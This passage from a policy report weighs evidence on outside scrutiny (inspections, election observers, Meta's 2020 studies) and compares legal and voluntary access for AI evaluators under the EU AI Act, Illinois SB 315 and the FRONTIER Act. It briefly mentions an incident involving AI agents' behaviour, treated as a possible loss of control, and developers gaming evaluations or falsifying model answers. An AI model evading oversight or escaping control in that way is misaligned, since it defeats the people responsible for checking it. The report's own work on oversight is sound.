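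This study needs more caution than the experiments. Torture declined in all 16 countries, and a government that has decided to stop torturing people may admit monitors, train its police and prosecute offenders at the same time. In *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, Petersen, a doctor, points out that Carver and Handley calculated correlations but didn't analyse how the protections affected one another. For instance, if monitors helped make police follow the detention rules, some of the effect credited to the rules would be due to the monitors.

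The Association for the Prevention of Torture, which commissioned the study, has acknowledged that only two of the countries had a working national monitoring body of the kind the UN's torture-prevention treaty requires, and only for part of the period. The study is therefore better evidence about outside visits in general than about the treaty's system.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, invited university researchers to study how its platforms affected that year's American election. This is probably the closest precedent for letting outsiders study a technology company's private data and systems. Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would record their plans and hypotheses in advance, publish in journals that anyone could read, and release anonymised data so that others could check the results. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University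 of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the work and comment on it publicly.

The results began to appear in July 2023. In one experiment, more than 20,000 Facebook users saw either the normal feed, sorted by an algorithm, or a chronological one. In another, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Neither change reduced political polarisation during the study, and removing reshared posts left people knowing less about politics. Users agreed to take part and were assigned at random, so this is good evidence about the effects of those changes over about three months, but it doesn't show how years of social media had already affected people's opinions.

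The academics had a good deal of independence. Meta didn't pay them, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), and they say they had the final word on their conclusions. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic team and chose its other 15 members. But Meta was closely involved in shaping the questions, methods and design, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. It also held all the data and supplied only certain kinds, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*.

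Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but not a model for future work. He called the arrangement "independence by permission" in a commentary quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. For example, he noticed that Meta's researchers expected the experiments with users' feeds to find small effects and pushed to finish those papers first, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*. Publishing in that order could give the public a misleading first impression even if every paper was accurate.

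Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, then wrote that the experiments added to evidence that key features of its platforms don't by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that some of the academics disagreed with how Meta presented their work. Meta couldn't veto the findings, but it had a much larger audience than the researchers.

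A more serious dispute followed in September 2024. In a letter to *Science*, which had published the feed experiment, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, partly to limit misinformation. They estimated that the share of misinformation in what users saw fell by at least 24%. The experiment had compared a chronological feed with Meta's algorithmic one, but for part of the experiment the algorithm was a temporary, more cautious version.

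The comparison is still valid for the weeks when it took place, but it can't show how people would have fared with Meta's usual algorithm, which is what most readers wanted to know. Meta could change what the researchers were measuring while they measured it. The company had good reasons to limit misinformation during a tense election, and the letter didn't show that it wanted to influence the study.

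AI evaluators could face the same problem if a developer strengthened its monitoring during their visit and relaxed it afterwards. They would need a dated record of changes to the models and safeguards, including those engineers made for other reasons. Developers could also appoint someone like Wagner, as Meta did. METR currently has to describe its own dealings with the companies it depends on. Someone in Wagner's position could watch both sides and publish an opinion about how free the evaluator had been.

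Unlike the other studies, Meta's project had no comparison group for measuring the effect of access itself. Other platforms didn't take part, and nobody knows what Meta would have published without the academics.

| Study | Sample | Who got more scrutiny | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace inspections, California | 409 inspected workplaces and 409 others | A lottery decided | 9% fewer injuries; 26% lower compensation costs | Someone has to report each injury |
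| Bank supervision, United States | Matched banks | The largest banks in each district | Less risky loans, with no loss of growth or profit | No lottery |
| Election observers, Armenia | Polling stations in both rounds of one election | Lists made without regard to expected fraud | Incumbent's share about six points lower, then about two | Fraud may have moved |
| Registration observers, Ghana | 868 electoral areas | Two lotteries decided | Growth 3.5 points lower where assigned an observer; 2.7 higher per observed area nearby | Nobody could tell which registrations were false |
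| Environmental auditors, Gujarat | 473 plants | A lottery decided | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance; pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower | Four changes tested together |
| Torture prevention | 16 countries over 30 years | Governments decided | Monitoring helped, but less than detention safeguards | Correlation only |
| Meta's election research | More than 20,000 users in the feed experiment | Meta invited the academics | No fall in polarisation | Meta controlled the data and the feed |

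### What AI developers lack

The experiments in California, Ghana and Gujarat all found that outside scrutiny improved conduct, and the weaker studies of banks, Armenian polling stations and prisons mostly had similar results. So we can reasonably expect some effect at AI developers too. But we can't estimate its size from these studies, because AI developers differ from the places studied in ways that probably affected the results.

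Most of the studies measured things that can be counted, such as injuries, registered voters or milligrams of a pollutant. There is no similar measure of how safely a developer trains and uses its models. Counting reported incidents could give the wrong answer. In Gujarat, auditors under the new system reported more pollution than auditors under the old one, although the plants were becoming cleaner. Anyone who saw only the official reports would have thought the reform had failed. Similarly, if evaluators help a developer notice more of its models' misbehaviour, its published incidents may rise while its safeguards improve.

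There are also very few leading AI developers, and even a lottery among 40 systems at one company would probably be too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose each system has an average of ten incidents a year, which occur independently, and outside access reduces them by 9%, as inspections did for injuries in California. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of systems needed in each group would be about:

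(1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 + 9.1) / 0.9² ≈ 185

With only 20 systems in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a fall of about a quarter or more. They could miss a smaller but useful improvement, so finding no significant effect would be weak evidence against access.

AI evaluators can't impose penalties either. In California, inspectors could fine an unsafe employer. In Gujarat, honest reports went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity, and the plants that became cleaner were mainly those at greatest risk of losing it. A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment may be more like the plants just over the legal limit, which had an honest auditor but little reason to change.

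## Does a legal right of access work better than an invitation?

People want a legal right of access mainly because a developer that invites evaluators can also stop inviting them. By early December 2026, European law allowed officials to demand information about AI models and test them, and Illinois had passed a law requiring outside audits from 2028. Neither law has yet led to a published assessment of a leading developer. The best evidence on how such a right works comes from researchers who have used another European law to get data from social media companies.

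### What European officials can demand

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose AI models. It can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can ask for access to the model, including its source code. The developer doesn't choose the experts. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

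The office can run an evaluation when a developer's answers to its questions are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It sent its first questions in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, monitoring and independent outside evaluations, and went to developers including makers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in the office's informal talks about compliance.

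According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it sends a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, Article 101 of the Act also allows fines for failing to answer. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Public accounts of the AI Office's first four months describe questions but no compulsory test of a model.

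The Act applies to models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside it. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, has more detailed terms for outside evaluators. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models. They can skip this testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary of the developer's own report.

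Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They suggest that queries alone might be enough to evaluate a minor update, while a much more capable model might require white-box access. The developer and the evaluator could easily disagree about which case applies to a new model.

### Illinois, California and New York

Three American states have laws on frontier AI, and only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers of the largest models must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on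 the result.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make auditors read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The audit clause doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or access to models. An auditor could argue that the job requires both, but "materials" doesn't usually refer to people.

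The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the Act and its own safety framework, and how good its internal controls are. The audit doesn't have to assess whether the framework is strict enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain what kind of information it removed and why. Like the public, state officials are entitled only to the redacted copy.

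California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Advocates wanted both laws to require audits, but lawmakers left them out, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains.

Two other California bills from 2025 deal with auditors but don't give them a right of access to companies. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence.

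### Congress and the White House

The strongest American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would make large developers hire an auditor each year on much the same terms as in Illinois, but the auditor could also demand access to staff and systems.

The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any important limits on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model, according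 to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue that refused one auditor for a year could therefore owe up to $365 million, or about 0.7% of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

The bill has not become law. In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own audit rules, and was aimed partly at the Illinois law. On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for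 One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte and add audits of AI systems that help to build new models. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Six companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the findings. The government doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

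| Law, bill or agreement | Who gets access | To what | Who chooses and pays | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office or its experts | Documents; models, including source code | The Commission chooses | No right to the findings |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators | "Appropriate" access to models and information | Developer chooses | A summary at most |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Annual auditor | Necessary materials, unredacted | Developer chooses and pays | Summary and redacted report |
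| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | No required auditor | — | — | Developers' own frameworks and reports |
| California SB 813, original bill | Certifiers, if a developer applies | What certification requires | Developer chooses among approved bodies | — |
| California AB 1405, bill | No new right of access | — | — | A register of auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Annual auditor; licensed verifier for the biggest developers | Records, staff and systems | Developer chooses and pays | Summary and redacted annual audit |
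| White House Accord | Auditor or evaluator | Unspecified | Developer chooses | Unspecified |

### A right that researchers have already tried to use

The EU's Digital Services Act is a useful test because it gives outsiders a right to data that technology companies would often rather withhold. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask for data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and how many people shared them. They can also apply for private data to a national regulator, which orders the platform to supply it if the application is approved. Researchers who use this second route must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge.

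The platform can't choose the researcher. It has 15 days to ask for changes to a request for private data, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

Access by invitation had proved unreliable. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to see which posts were spreading, and its replacement was open to fewer people.

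The legal right has been slow to replace them. Researchers couldn't apply for private data until 29 October 2025, more than two years after the Act began to apply to the largest platforms, because the Commission first had to write detailed rules. The record on public data is longer and fairly discouraging. X's terms of service banned researchers from collecting public data automatically, and the Commission found that X's application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers and partly for misleading account badges and a poor archive of advertisements. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requesting data so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data.

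A researcher can go to court instead, but the case may not be settled before the election they want to study. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, data on the coming German election. X challenged the order, and the election took place while the dispute continued.

The academics Meta invited in 2020 could run experiments on users' feeds, which Article 40 doesn't let researchers do. But Meta chose whom to invite and never had to repeat the exercise. Article 40 is open to researchers a platform dislikes, and a platform that obstructs them may eventually be fined.

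AI evaluators would probably find a legal right harder to use than social media researchers do. A regulator can define a set of posts precisely and check whether the platform has supplied it. A helpful answer from an engineer is much harder to define, and a resentful company could obey an order to provide interviews without telling the evaluator anything useful.

### What compulsion would change

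A developer can't quietly drop out of an annual assessment that the law requires. From 2028, readers in Illinois will know that each large developer should have published an audit, so a missing one will suggest a bad result. But a legal process can also be secret. The Commission hasn't named the companies it questioned in August, so the public can't tell which of them gave poor answers.

Compulsion can also reach companies that ignore invitations. The most direct evidence so far is that more than 30 of the companies that received the Commission's questions had stayed out of its informal talks. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and had also questioned Chinese companies, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). Arab48 describes the replies as being about safety and security, but Mondaq connects the figure of 30 with copyright and training data,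 so it is unclear how much the Commission learned about safety from companies that had never volunteered anything.

A legal right should also protect evaluators from losing access, which happened to the UK AI Security Institute when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1. But the EU's law covers models on the EU market, and a British equivalent might not have applied to a model offered only to American organisations. A government also can't easily demand access to a foreign company's model when that company's own government has asked the company to wait.

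### What compulsion might spoil

Some in the industry object to the burden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier federal draft. A more serious worry is that companies will do only what the law requires. Under the Illinois law, a developer could make its audit easier to pass by writing a vaguer safety framework. The behaviour of Meta, TikTok and X suggests that some companies will also resist the requirements. In Gujarat, honest audits did little to change factories that were only slightly over the pollution limit.

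Narrow legal definitions make minimal compliance easier. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack under California's SB 53, because the law defines critical safety incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Outsiders learned about the agents' behaviour from an investigation OpenAI had invited. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the attack, since it counts any loss of control of a model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt.

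Companies that fear fines may also write less down or send more of their discussions through lawyers, though nobody has measured this at AI developers. Illinois requires a developer to keep the unredacted audit report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but an auditor also needs the test logs and messages behind the report. Voluntary access doesn't avoid the problem, since Anthropic already withholds legally privileged documents from METR.

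Officials may not understand what they receive. In Illinois, developers will report to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which is better known for responding to disasters such as floods. The state leaves the technical work to private auditors, and MultiState notes that the delay until 2028 gives the auditors time to build expertise. The EU has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to support its officials, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The fixes that followed British and American government testing show that officials can be skilled, but developers invited them to do that testing, so it doesn't show that compulsion works.

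The best-supported objection is that compelled information often goes no further than officials. Illinois developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. Outsiders have wanted this information for years, but the law exempts it from freedom-of-information requests. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives the public more, because it lets METR publish without approval. Compulsion doesn't always lead to secrecy, though, since researchers who get private data under Article 40 must publish what they find.

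### A legal minimum with deeper access on top

A legal right of access and an invitation can work together, as they do in nuclear inspections. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept basic inspections and can volunteer for the wider Additional Protocol.

Suppose there are ten developers, each hiding one serious fault. Four invite embedded evaluators, who have a 60% chance of finding the fault at each company. On average they find 2.4 faults. If the law instead requires a shallower audit of all ten, with a 25% chance of success at each, auditors find 2.5. With both, and assuming that the two checks succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding the fault at each of the four willing companies is:

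1 − (0.4 × 0.75) = 70%

The average is then 2.8 faults at those four companies and 1.5 at the other six, for a total of 4.3. But if the four stop hosting embedded evaluators once the audit becomes law, the total falls back to 2.5. These percentages are invented. The comparison also assumes that all ten companies are equally risky, which probably understates the value of the law, because companies that refuse invitations may have more to hide.

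The law is best suited to things a regulator can specify and check, such as a fixed timetable, a public list of the assessments under way, a minimum supply of logs and model queries, and a duty to report any refusal. Invitations are better suited to things that depend on goodwill, such as an office next to the safety team and frank conversation.

The experiments by Goyal and colleagues could help legislators choose the minimum access to guarantee. A law against unequal treatment could rely mostly on allowing a large number of queries, while a law meant to catch developers that falsify their models' answers would need to guarantee some access beyond the final answers.

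Legislators could also give companies a reason to keep their embedded evaluators by letting the evaluators' work count towards the compulsory audit. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. An evaluator that already knew a company well could do the most technical part, and the verifier could check a sample of its results.

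Some existing partners might not qualify under the Illinois rule against financial interests. METR should qualify easily, because it takes no payment for its risk assessments. Accenture could find it harder, because it and Anthropic are investing in evaluation together. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so a court might have to decide what counts as one.

A legal right could also make voluntary access harder to withdraw, even if officials seldom used it. If Anthropic ended METR's access after an unwelcome report, the AI Office could demand documents and, if the response was inadequate, test the model itself, and Anthropic could neither choose nor dismiss this examiner. For this threat to work, officials would have to move much faster than the Commission did with X, because a developer may replace a model several times within two years.
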